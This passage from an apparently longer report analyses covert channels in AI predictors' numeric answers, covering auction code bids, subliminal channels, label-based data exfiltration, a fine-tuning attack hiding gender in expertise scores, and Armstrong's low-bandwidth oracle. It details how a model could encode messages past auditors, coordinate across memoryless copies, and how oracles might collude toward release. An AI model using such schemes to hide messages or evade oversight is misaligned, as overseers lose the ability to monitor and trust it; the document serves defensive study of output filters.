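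ZivariFard and colleagues show that when there are only two possible outputs, the condition for leaving no trace is that the innocent input's chance of producing a yes lies between the lowest and highest chances among the other inputs. If the honest predictor always outputs yes, any setting that sometimes produces a no will reveal the sender.

A sender that controls a predictor's output writes every answer, so it may be able to meet this condition more easily than one who tampers with existing traffic. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender who can write the cover material, rather than just disturb a noisy signal, can break the square-root law and hide a number of bits proportional to n.

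### What the auditor has to know

These models assume a well-informed auditor. In Cachin's model the auditor knows the honest distribution, in the game of Hopper and colleagues they can sample from it freely, and in the packet model they know the normal sizes and the hiding method but not the key.

A real auditor may know none of this. Each question has its own honest distribution, and in normal use the auditor sees only one answer to each question. Running the predictor again gives more samples, but if a sender has altered its answers, those samples come from Q, which the auditor may mistake for P.

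Even modest uncertainty about the noise can remove the square-root limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that the hidden message can grow in proportion to n if the auditor is unsure how noisy the channel is and the noise level stays the same for long enough. Suppose the honest noise is 0.010, but the auditor can't rule out 0.012 and so sets the alarm at 0.012. Harmsen and Pearlman's formula implies that a sender can then hide up to 0.26 bits in every answer for as long as the auditor remains unsure.

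*The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) states that perfect hiding is possible if the sender knows the honest source perfectly, while the square-root law applies if the sender's knowledge is imperfect and the auditor's is perfect. With photographs or prose, the sender is at a disadvantage because nobody has an accurate model of what people produce. Ryabko and Ryabko prove that for some very complex sources, any perfectly secure method that hides a constant number of bits per symbol needs a program of exponential length. A probability with bell-shaped noise is far simpler to imitate.

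The sender can still fail to hide the message. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich, in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, warn that real hiding systems often fail because their designers overestimate how well the system can sample innocent outputs. A process inside a predictor would similarly need an accurate model of how the predictor's honest answers vary. But the auditor can exploit a mistake only with a reliable benchmark for those answers. A separately trained predictor is a poor benchmark, because its honest answers may differ from the suspect's by much more than the small shift that carries the message.

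## How well has hiding messages in numeric answers worked?

People hid messages in the last digits of numbers before anyone trained a model to do it. In the 1990s, American phone companies used the last digits of prices to threaten one another. Those digits, like the last digits of a probability, hardly matter for the number's main purpose.

### Code bids in the spectrum auctions

Between August 1996 and January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone frequencies. It had divided the country into 493 numbered markets, each with licences labelled D, E and F. Companies bid on many licences at once, in rounds, and after each round the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. Bids were in whole dollars and often in the millions, so changing the last three digits cost almost nothing. *Collusive Bidding in the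 FCC Spectrum Auctions* (1999) describes how some companies put market numbers in those digits, which Cramton and Schwartz call code bidding.

US West and McLeod, for example, were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod had the top bid, $287,000, on a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where nobody had challenged it for 35 rounds. In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that US West was bidding there because of Rochester. McLeod bid $345,000 to take Waterloo back and then bid on Rochester again. US West responded by bidding $62,378 on another of McLeod's licences, in Marshalltown, Iowa, and McLeod gave up on Rochester.

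Naming one of 493 markets takes 8.9 bits, and the last three digits of a bid can hold 9.97 bits. The Waterloo bid ended in 378 rather than 000, which made it about 0.1% higher.

To measure how common this was, Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids for signs of retaliation, such as a company suddenly bidding on a licence held by a rival that had just outbid it elsewhere. They then checked the candidates by hand, because unusual digits didn't prove that a bid contained a message. More than 1,500 bids ended in 1, probably to beat a round number by a dollar, and one company ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature.

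They confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation. Code bids appeared in 23, and in 12 of those the company that sent the signal won the licence it wanted within five rounds. Retaliation without coded digits succeeded in 7 of the other 14 bouts. The success rates are almost the same, although the numbers are small and uncoded threats had to meet a stricter standard of evidence to be counted. McLeod, for example, could probably have guessed what a sudden bid on Waterloo meant even if its last digits had been 000.

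The amount of money the signals saved is less clear. Cramton and Schwartz estimate that signalling directly cost the government between $12 million and $18 million on the licences involved, out of more than $2 billion raised. But the six of 153 bidders that regularly signalled won about 40% of the spectrum by population covered. They paid $2.52 per person for D and E licences, compared with $4.34 for everyone else. After adjusting for differences between markets, they still paid less, at $3.06 compared with $4.41.

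Cramton and Schwartz suspect that the threat of retaliation discouraged rivals even in markets where nobody sent a signal, but the evidence is circumstantial. The companies that signalled may have paid less for other reasons. For the F licences, where competition was stronger, they paid about the same average price as other bidders.

The FCC later made companies choose from preset bid increments, so they could no longer set the last digits. An early version of this rule offered nine amounts, so each bid could still carry 3.2 bits. Cramton and Schwartz warned that companies could keep retaliating without coding messages in the digits.

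### A hidden message that inspectors would approve

The auction codes were public, and the regulators noticed them. Gustavus Simmons, who came up with the prison story, had earlier found a way to hide a message from an inspector who was looking for one. He worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of subliminal channels to a plan the United States was considering in 1978. The plan would have let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) explains that a sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile". A Soviet-built cryptographic module would attach a checksum to prove the report was genuine.

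Simmons realised that the module could choose the checksum to reveal something about the missile's location. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo out of 1,000.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the basic trick with a simplified example. A sensor adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts the resulting 64 bits. The receiver decrypts them and accepts the message only if it ends in 16 zeros. A random 64-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing this test, so forgery is difficult. The country hosting the sensor has the decryption key, so it can check that the message contains only what both sides agreed. It can't forge messages because it lacks the encryption key.

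Suppose the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text. The host sees the expected message whichever key the sensor used. The receiver, who knows both keys, can encrypt the message again with each and see which result matches what the sensor sent. The choice of key therefore carries one hidden bit.

Hiding this bit weakens the protection against forgery. Twice as many 64-bit strings now pass the test, so a random string has a 1 in 32,768 chance of passing. In general, if a system with r bits of authentication hides an ℓ-bit message, r − ℓ bits of protection remain. A sender who hides a message in a forecast similarly gives up some accuracy.

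Some digital signatures allow a hidden message without this loss. The signer picks a random number for each message, so the same message has many valid signatures. In two schemes that Simmons analyses, the signer can replace the random number with a secret message of the same length as the open one. The receiver needs the signer's private key to read it. Other people can still verify the signature, but they can't easily tell that it contains a secret message. The random number gives the signer the same freedom as the hospital predictor's coin toss between 0.70 and 0.71.

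Simmons reports that the first channels could carry only a couple of bits, while later ones could hide a couple of hundred in the most popular kinds of signature. The United States never used the missile plan, so that case doesn't show how well such a channel would have worked in practice. According to ScienceBlogs, the National Security Agency accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. Simmons wrote that the plan was cancelled because of its cost. The details are uncertain, because he wrote his account about 20 years later, and one of the blog's readers suspects that he named the wrong missile.

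### Recovering training data through labels

US West could type the digits it wanted, and an engineer could build Simmons's two keys into a sensor. With a trained model, the code has to end up in the weights. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed how an outsider could get it there without changing the training algorithm.

In their scenario, a company trains a classifier on private data using someone else's code. The training computer is cut off from the outside world, so the code's author can't see the data or the training. The author can later query the finished model like any other customer, but receives only the predicted label, not probabilities.

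The attack uses data augmentation, a common practice in which software adds altered copies of real examples to the training set. The attacker's code instead adds synthetic examples whose labels encode private data. For a classifier with two classes, one label stands for 0 and the other for 1. The model learns its normal task and also memorises the synthetic examples. The attacker then generates the same examples again, submits them to the model and reads the private data from the labels it returns.

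The scheme sends a whole number of bits per answer, so two classes give 1 bit and ten classes give 3. Song and colleagues recovered 17 complete training images from a model that classified faces only as male or female. The model was almost exactly as accurate as one trained normally.

Recovering this much data took many queries, because the attacker gets only one bit from each answer. The images in the face collections had at least 2,500 pixels each, so even at 4 bits per greyscale pixel, 17 of them would contain at least 170,000 bits.

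Song and colleagues also hid data in the weights themselves. One method was to overwrite the last few binary digits of each weight, much like changing the last digit of a forecast. A text classifier with data encoded directly in its weights leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy. But to read this kind of message, the attacker needs a copy of the model, not just its answers.

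The label attack can use the full capacity of each answer because nobody needs a correct answer to the synthetic questions. One effective type of synthetic image was black except for a single pixel. The sender can give such an image either label because it is neither male nor female, and the choice has little effect on how the model classifies real faces. A sender who has to hide a message in a prediction of a patient's risk of returning to hospital has much less freedom. However, the label attack is easy to spot if someone looks at the queries, since few genuine customers would submit thousands of nearly black images.

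### A private fact in an expertise score

*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to a predictor's normal use, in which the model answers a genuine question and has to stay close to the honest answer. The system issues certificates based on people's private data. For example, a shopper might want to show a review site that she knows about electronics without revealing everything she has bought. A language model on protected hardware reads her purchase history and gives her a score, which the hardware signs. The site receives only the signed score.

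The site may be allowed to supply its own version of the model, which creates a risk. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, could make the model better at judging expertise, but it could also teach the model to reveal a private fact through the score.

Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the attacker starts from a publicly known model and has to publish the fine-tuning data and the resulting weights. Every score in the training data must be one that an honest judge could have given. The final score must meet the same condition, because the shopper sees it before deciding whether to share it. The attacker wins if the final score meets this condition and reveals the answer to one yes/no question about the shopper.

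In the experiment, scores ran from 0 to 100. The honest score was the one the model gave before fine-tuning, and anything within 5 points of it was acceptable. The attacker changed each score in the training data to end in 0 for one value of the secret and in 5 for the other, which never requires a change of more than 5 points. For example, an honest score of 72 would become 70 for a woman and 75 for a man.

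The researchers tested two secrets, each of which split the users evenly. One was gender, which appeared at the start of the model's input. The other was whether the user had bought a Labubu, a collectible plush toy, which stood in for any purchase someone might want to keep private. They used real Amazon purchase histories and inserted a Labubu purchase at a random point for half the users. For each test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on data from 1,000 users.

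They also trained versions that ignored the 5-point limit and answered 0 or 1 according to the secret. These showed how well the model could learn to reveal each fact when its score didn't have to be believable.

| Secret | Limit on the score | Correct guesses | Information per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 97–100% | 0.81–1.00 bits |
| Toy purchase | None | 85–95% | 0.39–0.71 bits |
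| Gender | Within 5 points | 55–65% | 0.007–0.07 bits |
| Toy purchase | Within 5 points | 45–55% | At most 0.007 bits |

The ranges cover purchase histories of different lengths. With the 5-point limit, guesses about gender were somewhat better than chance, but guesses about the toy were not.

### Turning accuracy into bits

The last column of the table treats each score as a symmetric channel, in which both values of the secret are equally likely and equally often misread. If the reader guesses correctly with probability a, the information in bits is

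I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

An accuracy of 60% gives 1 − 0.442 − 0.529 = 0.029 bits, and 97% gives 0.81 bits. The same calculation applies to Shannon's noisy line.

When the reader's accuracy, a, is near 50%, the information is roughly 2.9 × (a − ½)² bits, so halving the reader's advantage over chance cuts the information to a quarter. An accuracy of 55% gives only 0.007 bits. A reader who was right 45% of the time could get the same amount by reversing every guess, but only if they knew in advance to do so. In the toy test, accuracies fell on both sides of 50%, which suggests chance rather than a usable code.

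The figures are minimums for a given accuracy, because the score carries more information when errors fall unevenly on the two values. For example, if the reader always recognises women but recognises men only 20% of the time, overall accuracy is still 60%, but the score carries 0.11 bits instead of 0.029. In that case, a guess of "man" is always right, while a guess of "woman" is right only 56% of the time.

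At 60% accuracy, the site's estimate of the chance that a given shopper is a woman moves from 50% to either 60% or 40%. At 97%, the site can be nearly certain of the shopper's gender.

### Room in the window

The 5-point limit allows far more information than the attack sent. There are 11 whole numbers from 5 below the honest score to 5 above it, so the score can carry up to log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits. The best result for gender, 0.07 bits, is about 2% of that.

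A reader doesn't need to know the honest score to get all 3.46 bits. The sender and reader can agree that the message is the remainder after dividing the score by 11. Any 11 consecutive numbers include each possible remainder exactly once. If the honest score is 72, the sender could choose 67 to send a remainder of 1, 68 to send 2, and so on up to 77 to send 0. The method works for honest scores from 5 to 95, because closer to the ends of the scale some of the 11 numbers would be below 0 or above 100.

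Most of the gap between 3.46 and 0.07 bits is unrelated to the size of the window. The attack was designed to send only one bit, and ordinary software that knew the honest score and the shopper's gender could have sent it without error. But the model had to learn from 1,000 examples to judge expertise and adjust the last digit at the same time. It learned to report gender almost perfectly when that was its only task.

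Breckenridge and colleagues attribute the weak result to the narrow range of acceptable scores, which means each hidden bit requires a larger change in the model's behaviour. They contrast this with earlier experiments in which language models leaked entire secret keys through their choice of words. A sentence usually has many acceptable next words, so a sender can divide them into groups that stand for different bits and nudge the model towards the right group. They expect such attacks would become feasible if a certificate included a written explanation as well as a score.

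The position of the secret may also matter. Gender always appeared in the same place, while the toy was one purchase somewhere in a long list. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that the model may have had trouble picking out the toy during fine-tuning. If so, the near-chance result is weaker evidence about the 5-point limit. But when the model could answer directly, it reported the toy in 85% to 95% of cases, so it could find the toy in the list.

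### Why the result is a lower bound

Breckenridge and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, not as strong evidence that the system protects privacy. They tried one simple code on one small model, and a better code, more training data or a stronger model might recover more. They expect an attacker who controlled the whole model or wrote its instructions to do only modestly better, because fine-tuning is already a powerful tool. But simple software could send a full bit under the same limit, so their experiment doesn't rule out a much larger improvement.

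The limit of 5 points may also be stricter than a real shopper could enforce. On a similar scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically disagreed by 1 or 2 points about the same person, which corresponds to roughly 10 or 20 points on the longer scale. If the shopper accepted scores within 10 points of the honest one, each score could take 21 values and carry 4.39 bits.

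An auditor of these certificates also can't detect the shift from later outcomes, because no event settles whether a shopper deserved 72 or 75 for expertise. If the score were instead a percentage forecast with an honest value of 70, an auditor with an ideal reference would need about 3,400 outcomes to detect, at two standard deviations, a message that used all 11 values.

However, an auditor could easily find this particular attack in the published training data by sorting the scores by gender, since every man's score ends in 5 and every woman's in 0. Each score looks reasonable by itself, and Dai and Wang found that models' stated confidence often ends in 0 or 5, so those endings aren't suspicious. The pattern would be harder to find if the auditor didn't know which secret to look for. A sender could also scramble the bit with a secret key, but the model would then have to learn the scrambling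 too.

Each test measured what a single score reveals. Breckenridge and colleagues warn that the leakage accumulates when the same purchase history is used for many certificates, and anyone deploying the system would have to allow for this.

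## How does leakage add up over many answers?

Ceilings add. If each of n answers can take M distinguishable values, there are Mⁿ possible sequences of answers, and a choice among them carries at most

log₂(Mⁿ) = n log₂ M bits.

Two whole-number percentages from 0 to 100 can form 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs, so together they can carry up to 13.3 bits, twice the maximum for one. Restricting each answer to a small set of options therefore limits how much information the predictor can send per answer, but not the total it can send over many answers.

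Suppose a sender wants to convey a 1,000-bit message, enough for about 210 letters at 4.7 bits each, and the hospital asks for 100 forecasts a day.

| Hidden bits per answer | Example | Answers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.39 | Any of 21 values within 0.01 of the honest answer | 228 | Just over 2 days |
| 1 | An odd or even last digit | 1,000 | 10 days |
| 0.03 | A reader who guesses each hidden bit correctly 60% of the time | At least 33,000 | 11 months |

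In the last case the sender needs an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the reader can recover the message even when many symbols are wrong. The figure of 33,000 assumes a nearly ideal code. A crude code would repeat each bit and have the reader take the majority. It would need about 450 repetitions per bit, or 450,000 answers, to give the reader a 99% chance of getting all 1,000 bits right.

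Measured leakage is harder to add up than ceilings. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures*, note that the total is at most the sum of the separate leaks if the answers are conditionally independent. Answers are conditionally independent if one gives no further information about another once the secret is known.

A sender can break that condition. Suppose it puts a random bit in the last digit of one answer. In the next answer, it puts the same bit if the secret is "no" and the opposite bit if the secret is "yes". Each answer alone reveals nothing about the secret, but a reader who compares the two learns it. An auditor who measured the answers one at a time and added the results would find no leakage. The ceiling still holds because it is calculated from the number of possible sequences, regardless of how the sender chooses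 among them.

### Asking the same question again

A sender can send more bits with each different question. For example, the chance that a patient returns within 30 days and the chance within 60 days have different honest answers, and the sender can alter the last digits of both.

If the predictor is deterministic, repeating a question word for word produces the same number and leaks nothing more. *Asymptotic information leakage under one-try attacks* (Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini, 2014) confirms that any deterministic system leaks as much about a fixed secret in one observation as in many. But rewording the question can leak more, because a trained network receives "within 30 days" and "within the next 30 days" as different inputs. A sender could answer 0.703 to one and 0.698 to the other.

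When an output filter adds new noise to every answer, a reader can learn more by repeating the same question. Suppose the noise is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the reader wants to know whether the predictor reported 0.700 or 0.703. The reader asks the question m times, averages the answers, and guesses 0.703 if the average is above 0.7015. Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging divides the variance of the noise by m and its standard deviation by √m.

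| Answers averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 56% |
| 25 | 0.002 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 93% |
| 400 | 0.0005 | 99.9% |

Averaging recovers only what the predictor put into its answer before the filter added noise. Each noisy answer carries about 0.016 bits about which of the two numbers the predictor gave. 400 answers can reveal at most 1 bit in total, not the 6.4 bits found by adding them up, because there are only two possible numbers.

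Wu and colleagues prove that the information from such repeats approaches its limit exponentially fast, at a rate set by the two values of the secret that are hardest to tell apart. In the hospital example, the reader's remaining uncertainty eventually halves about every 60 answers. A filter could prevent this by storing its noise, so that a repeated question gets the same noisy answer.

### What leakage does to a single guess

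Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret input. Many researchers measured this with mutual information until Smith argued, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), that an average number of bits can hide the main danger, which is that someone guesses the secret on the first try.

Smith compares two programs that handle a random secret of, for example, 80 bits. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the secret's last 11 binary digits. Measured by mutual information, the second leaks slightly more, 11 bits compared with 10.2. But an attacker who sees the second program's output has only a 1 in 2⁶⁹ chance of guessing the rest of the secret, while the first program reveals the whole secret one time in eight.

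Smith's alternative starts from the vulnerability V, the probability of the secret's most likely value. This is an attacker's best chance of guessing correctly in one try. The min-entropy of the secret is log₂(1/V), and the leakage is

log₂(V after seeing the output / V before),

where the "after" figure is an average over the possible outputs. Each bit of min-entropy leakage therefore doubles the attacker's chance. By this measure, the program that sometimes prints the whole secret leaks about 77 bits, and the other still leaks 11.

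Smith proves that a deterministic program with M possible outputs leaks exactly log₂ M bits if all values of the secret are equally likely. Even if the program is random or some secrets are more likely than others, one output can multiply the chance of guessing the secret correctly by at most M, and n such outputs can multiply it by at most Mⁿ. For example, three yes/no answers from a predictor can raise the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8 in 10,000.

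How close the leakage gets to this limit depends on the questions. A password checker reports whether a guess equals the secret, while a comparison reports whether the secret is larger than the guess. Smith notes that a single use of either leaks 1 bit of min-entropy. However, k password checks can separate the possible secrets into only k + 1 groups, while k comparisons can separate them into 2^k. An attacker knows a 32-bit secret exactly after 32 comparisons, but has only about a 1 in 130 million chance of knowing or guessing it after 32 password checks. Smith considers this a concern for the theory, because the leakage of one test doesn't determine the leakage of a series.

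### When repetition leaks only slowly

Repeated observations of one fixed secret can leak much less than n log₂ M bits. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) studies attackers who try to learn a secret key from how long a device takes to use it. The device blinds each message, scrambling it at random before the key operates on it. The attacker therefore can't control what the device computes, and each measured time is a fresh random draw from a distribution that depends on the key.

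Under these conditions, the order of the observations reveals nothing about the key. Only the number of times each value occurs matters. A series of n yes/no answers has 2ⁿ possible orders, but the number of yeses can take only n + 1 values. With M possible answers, the number of different tallies is

(n + M − 1)! / (n! (M − 1)!),

which is at most (n + 1)^M. As Boreale and colleagues report, Köpf and Smith showed that if all secrets are equally likely, repeated observations multiply an attacker's chance of a correct guess by at most the number of tallies. The leakage in bits is therefore at most M log₂(n + 1), which grows only logarithmically with the number of answers.

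For n yes/no answers, the tally limits the leak about the fixed secret to log₂(n + 1) bits. That is at most 9.97 bits for a thousand answers and 19.9 bits for a million. If each answer has 21 possible values, 228 answers can leak at most 97 bits, while a sender who chose each answer could transmit 1,000 bits.

Slow growth in leakage does little to protect a small secret. Boreale and colleagues apply their results to Crowds, a system in which members hide who sent a message by passing it to one another at random. In their example, 5 members are spies and 20 are honest. When a spy receives a message, there is a 46.8% chance that the person who passed it on is the original sender, and a 2.8% chance for each other honest member.

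Identifying one of 20 people takes 4.3 bits. Boreale and colleagues prove that if the same person keeps sending and the spies watch 1,000 runs, the chance of misidentifying the sender falls below 1%. Far fewer runs should be enough, because in 20 runs the spies would on average catch the real sender about nine times and each other member less than once. This is why Crowds normally avoids repeating runs.

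The logarithmic limit could apply to an honest predictor that leaks by accident when someone repeats a question under fresh noise, but it doesn't apply to a sender who chooses each answer. The proof assumes that every answer comes from the same distribution, so that shuffling the answers loses no information. A sender can put the first bit of a message in the first answer, the second bit in the second, and so on. The order then carries information, and the limit returns to n log₂ M.

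Other models in this field give the attacker more control. Backes and Köpf distinguish attackers who choose the messages a device processes from those who can't see or control them. Boreale and Pampaloni's *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* allows attackers to adapt as they go. This control lets the reader pick better questions, which is different from a sender's freedom to pick the answers.

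### The low-bandwidth oracle

The most direct attempt to make an AI safe by limiting how many bits it can send is the low-bandwidth oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). The paper makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants as much reward as possible, and escaping from its confinement would give it the maximum. The paper also assumes that at least one message would persuade or trick people into releasing the oracle, so an oracle that could write anything would write that message.

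The remedy is a list of allowed answers that contains no message likely to lead to an escape. The most restrictive version allows one question and two answers, yes and no. To let the oracle say more, the designers would estimate the length K of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't give a value for K.

The oracle's reward depends on its answer and on what happens afterwards. If L is a list of companies and the question is which stock will do best next week, a suitable reward is

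R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 32 companies, which is 5 bits, the best choice earns 1, the second best earns 30/31 and the worst earns 0.

People read the answer before the week is over, so they may make it come true by buying the stock. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

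The reward must also be episodic, meaning that the oracle tries to maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release. The short list limits what the oracle can do with one answer, and the episodic reward is meant to remove any incentive to spread a plan over several.

Some useful questions need a longer list of possible answers. Armstrong's later post *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, gives the example of choosing one of a million AI safety projects to fund. The funders would also support a second project at random, and reward the oracle if its choice did better over a year. The oracle's choice holds 19.9 bits. If the designers trust the oracle with only 5 bits at a time, they have to divide the question into four parts.

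### Why two safe answers can make an unsafe pair

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a smaller version of this problem. The designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. But each oracle could supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message. If someone read the halves together and the message led to the oracles' release, both would collect the maximum reward.

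The designers checked the 32 answers on the list L, but a reader who receives two answers sees one of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs in L × L, which nobody checked. A pair can have effects that neither answer has alone. For example, if each answer gives two digits of a four-digit door code, a reader with one answer still has 100 possibilities to try, while a reader with both can open the door. The length limit fails for the same reason, since each answer is shorter than K bits but the pair may not be. For any K, n answers with M possible values each can together carry K bits once n log₂ M is at least K.

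Checking every pair would work for this list, but the number of combinations grows too quickly to check them all in general. Four 5-bit answers already have more than a million combinations.

Armstrong and O'Rourke instead propose to verify each part of the answer before asking for the next. The designers run the first oracle, check that its 5 bits are half of the correct answer, reward it and shut it down, and only then run the second. If they can't verify the first half until they have seen the second, the oracles could collude. As a similar precaution, the rules of *Contest* let each oracle run only once per episode and required entrants who wanted several oracles on one problem to explain why that would be safe.

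Verification limits leakage less for probabilities than for a definite 5-bit answer. If exactly one such answer is correct and the designers can check it, they can reject any other choice. But when a patient returns to hospital, the outcome doesn't show whether the honest forecast was 0.700 or 0.703, so a sender could pass the check and still hide part of a message in the last digit. Giving the reward early would remove the incentive for a purely reward-maximizing oracle to send messages, but it wouldn't affect a code that an engineer had planted in the weights.

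A commenter on *Oracle paper*, a post announcing the work, also questioned the episodic reward, asking whether relying on it meant simply assuming that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong replied that the designers give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can make that goal episodic and train the oracle in the same way. His reply answers the objection for an oracle that pursues the goal its designers specified, but it is weaker for a trained network, which may have acquired a different goal, as Bengio and colleagues worry.

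### Coordinating without memory

The Scientist AI keeps no memory between queries, so a sender inside it has no record of which parts of a message it has already sent. Separate runs can still coordinate because they share the same weights, which can store both the message and a code table. The query can then determine which part of the message each run sends.

A case number would be enough for the sender to choose which bit to send. If the message has 1,000 bits, the sender can use the last three digits to pick one, and 1,000 consecutive cases will deliver them all. A date and time or a spreadsheet row number could also work. The reader needs to see these labels too, or at least know the order of the queries.

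If a query contains nothing like a number, the sender and the reader can still derive one from its wording. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Both can apply it to the question to find out which bit the answer carries. Some bits will come up many times before others come up once, so delivering all 1,000 bits would take about 7,500 different questions on average.

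A better code removes nearly all of this waste. For each answer, the hash selects about half of the 1,000 message bits, and the hidden bit shows whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Each answer is then one equation, and the reader needs about 1,002 answers on average to solve for the whole message. So in principle, a sender without memory loses almost no capacity.

In practice, it makes the sender's task harder. The network would have to compute the hash and the odd-or-even check correctly while producing a believable forecast. The small model that Breckenridge and colleagues fine-tuned had trouble hiding even one fact in a believable score. The case-number code would be easier to learn, but a network would still have to link each number to the right bit.

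Total leakage also depends on where the secret is stored. If training stored it in the weights, the answer to any query can carry a piece of it. If the secret is in one patient's file, only answers to queries that include the file can reveal it, so k answers about that patient carry at most k log₂ M bits. A sender without memory can't combine facts from two patients' files that it sees in separate queries, but a reader who collects the answers can.

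Pasting earlier answers into a new query removes these restrictions. The sender can then see what it has already sent, continue from there and repeat anything that the filter garbled. It can also use facts from earlier queries if the user includes them.

An oracle that chooses its answers to gain something also needs a reason to expect the other runs to cooperate. A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that an oracle might treat its own choice as evidence about the others. If it gives a dangerous answer, oracles that reason the same way have probably done so too. The oracles don't need to communicate for this to work, and an episodic reward doesn't rule it out, because one of the others might free the oracle before its episode ends.

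*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, is more optimistic. It argues that developers can readily avoid collusion among question-answering systems, even superintelligent ones, by making collusion a losing strategy. How easy that is depends partly on how much the systems have in common. Copies of one predictor start with the same weights, so they already share any code those weights contain, while separately trained systems would first have to find a shared code.

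## How many bits do rounding, noise and rate limits take away?

Rounding, noise and rate limits can shrink a hidden message even if nobody detects it. They also make the honest answers less useful, so designers have to weigh the bits each defence removes against the usefulness lost.

The output filter has to do the rounding, add the noise and enforce the rate limits. If the predictor rounded its own answers, a sender inside it could choose between 0.70 and 0.71 to encode part of a message, and it could manipulate the noise in the same way. When separate code handles these steps, the sender controls only what goes into the filter. The filter can also be short enough for people to check line by line, which nobody can do with a network's weights.

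Users still need assurance that the filter is running. The protected hardware that Breckenridge and colleagues use signs a record of the code it has loaded, so an outsider can check which program produced a score. This assurance is incomplete because attackers with physical access to the machine can extract its signing key.

### What rounding costs

Suppose the filter rounds every probability to the nearest multiple of h. If the honest answers are spread evenly between multiples, the rounding error is equally likely to be anywhere from −h/2 to h/2, and its average square is h²/12. Shifting a forecast by δ adds δ² to the expected Brier score, so rounding adds h²/12 on average.

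The number of bits that remain is the base-2 logarithm of the number of multiples of h between 0 and 1. The table also shows the effect of hiding one bit in each rounded answer, using even multiples for 0 and odd multiples for 1. Half the time, the nearest multiple already stands for the right bit. Otherwise the sender uses the next nearest. On average, the message adds h²/4 to the Brier score, three times as much as rounding adds.

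| Step h | Values | Ceiling (bits) | Brier cost of rounding | Extra Brier cost of one hidden bit | Outcomes needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 9.97 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 27 million |
| 0.01 | 101 | 6.66 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 270,000 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 4.39 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 11,000 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 3.46 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 2,700 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 2.58 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 670 |

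The last column assumes true probabilities near 0.70 and an auditor who can compare the answers with honestly rounded ones, at two standard deviations.

Rounding to whole percentages removes a third of the bits in a three-decimal answer and reduces accuracy by less than almost any real predictor's own mistakes do. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 instead of 0.01 removes about as many bits again but makes the loss of accuracy a hundred times as large, at 0.00083. That is still only a third of the 0.0025 that a typical error of 0.05 adds.

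Coarse steps also make a hidden message easier to notice, because the sender has to change the answer by more. If a sender can move the hospital's 0.70 by at most 0.01, steps of 0.001 allow 21 values, or 4.39 bits. Whole percentages allow only 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71, or 1.58 bits. With steps of 0.1, every value in that range rounds to 0.7, so the answer carries no message.

When answers are rounded to the nearest 0.1, the sender can still hide bits in answers that lie close to a rounding boundary. An honest answer of 0.648 rounds to 0.6, but adding 0.005 makes it round to 0.7. If honest answers are spread evenly, about a fifth of them lie within 0.01 of a boundary. A sender limited to shifts of that size can therefore hide at most 0.2 bits per answer on average. To send more, it has to make larger shifts, which reduce accuracy more.

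### Rare events need uneven steps

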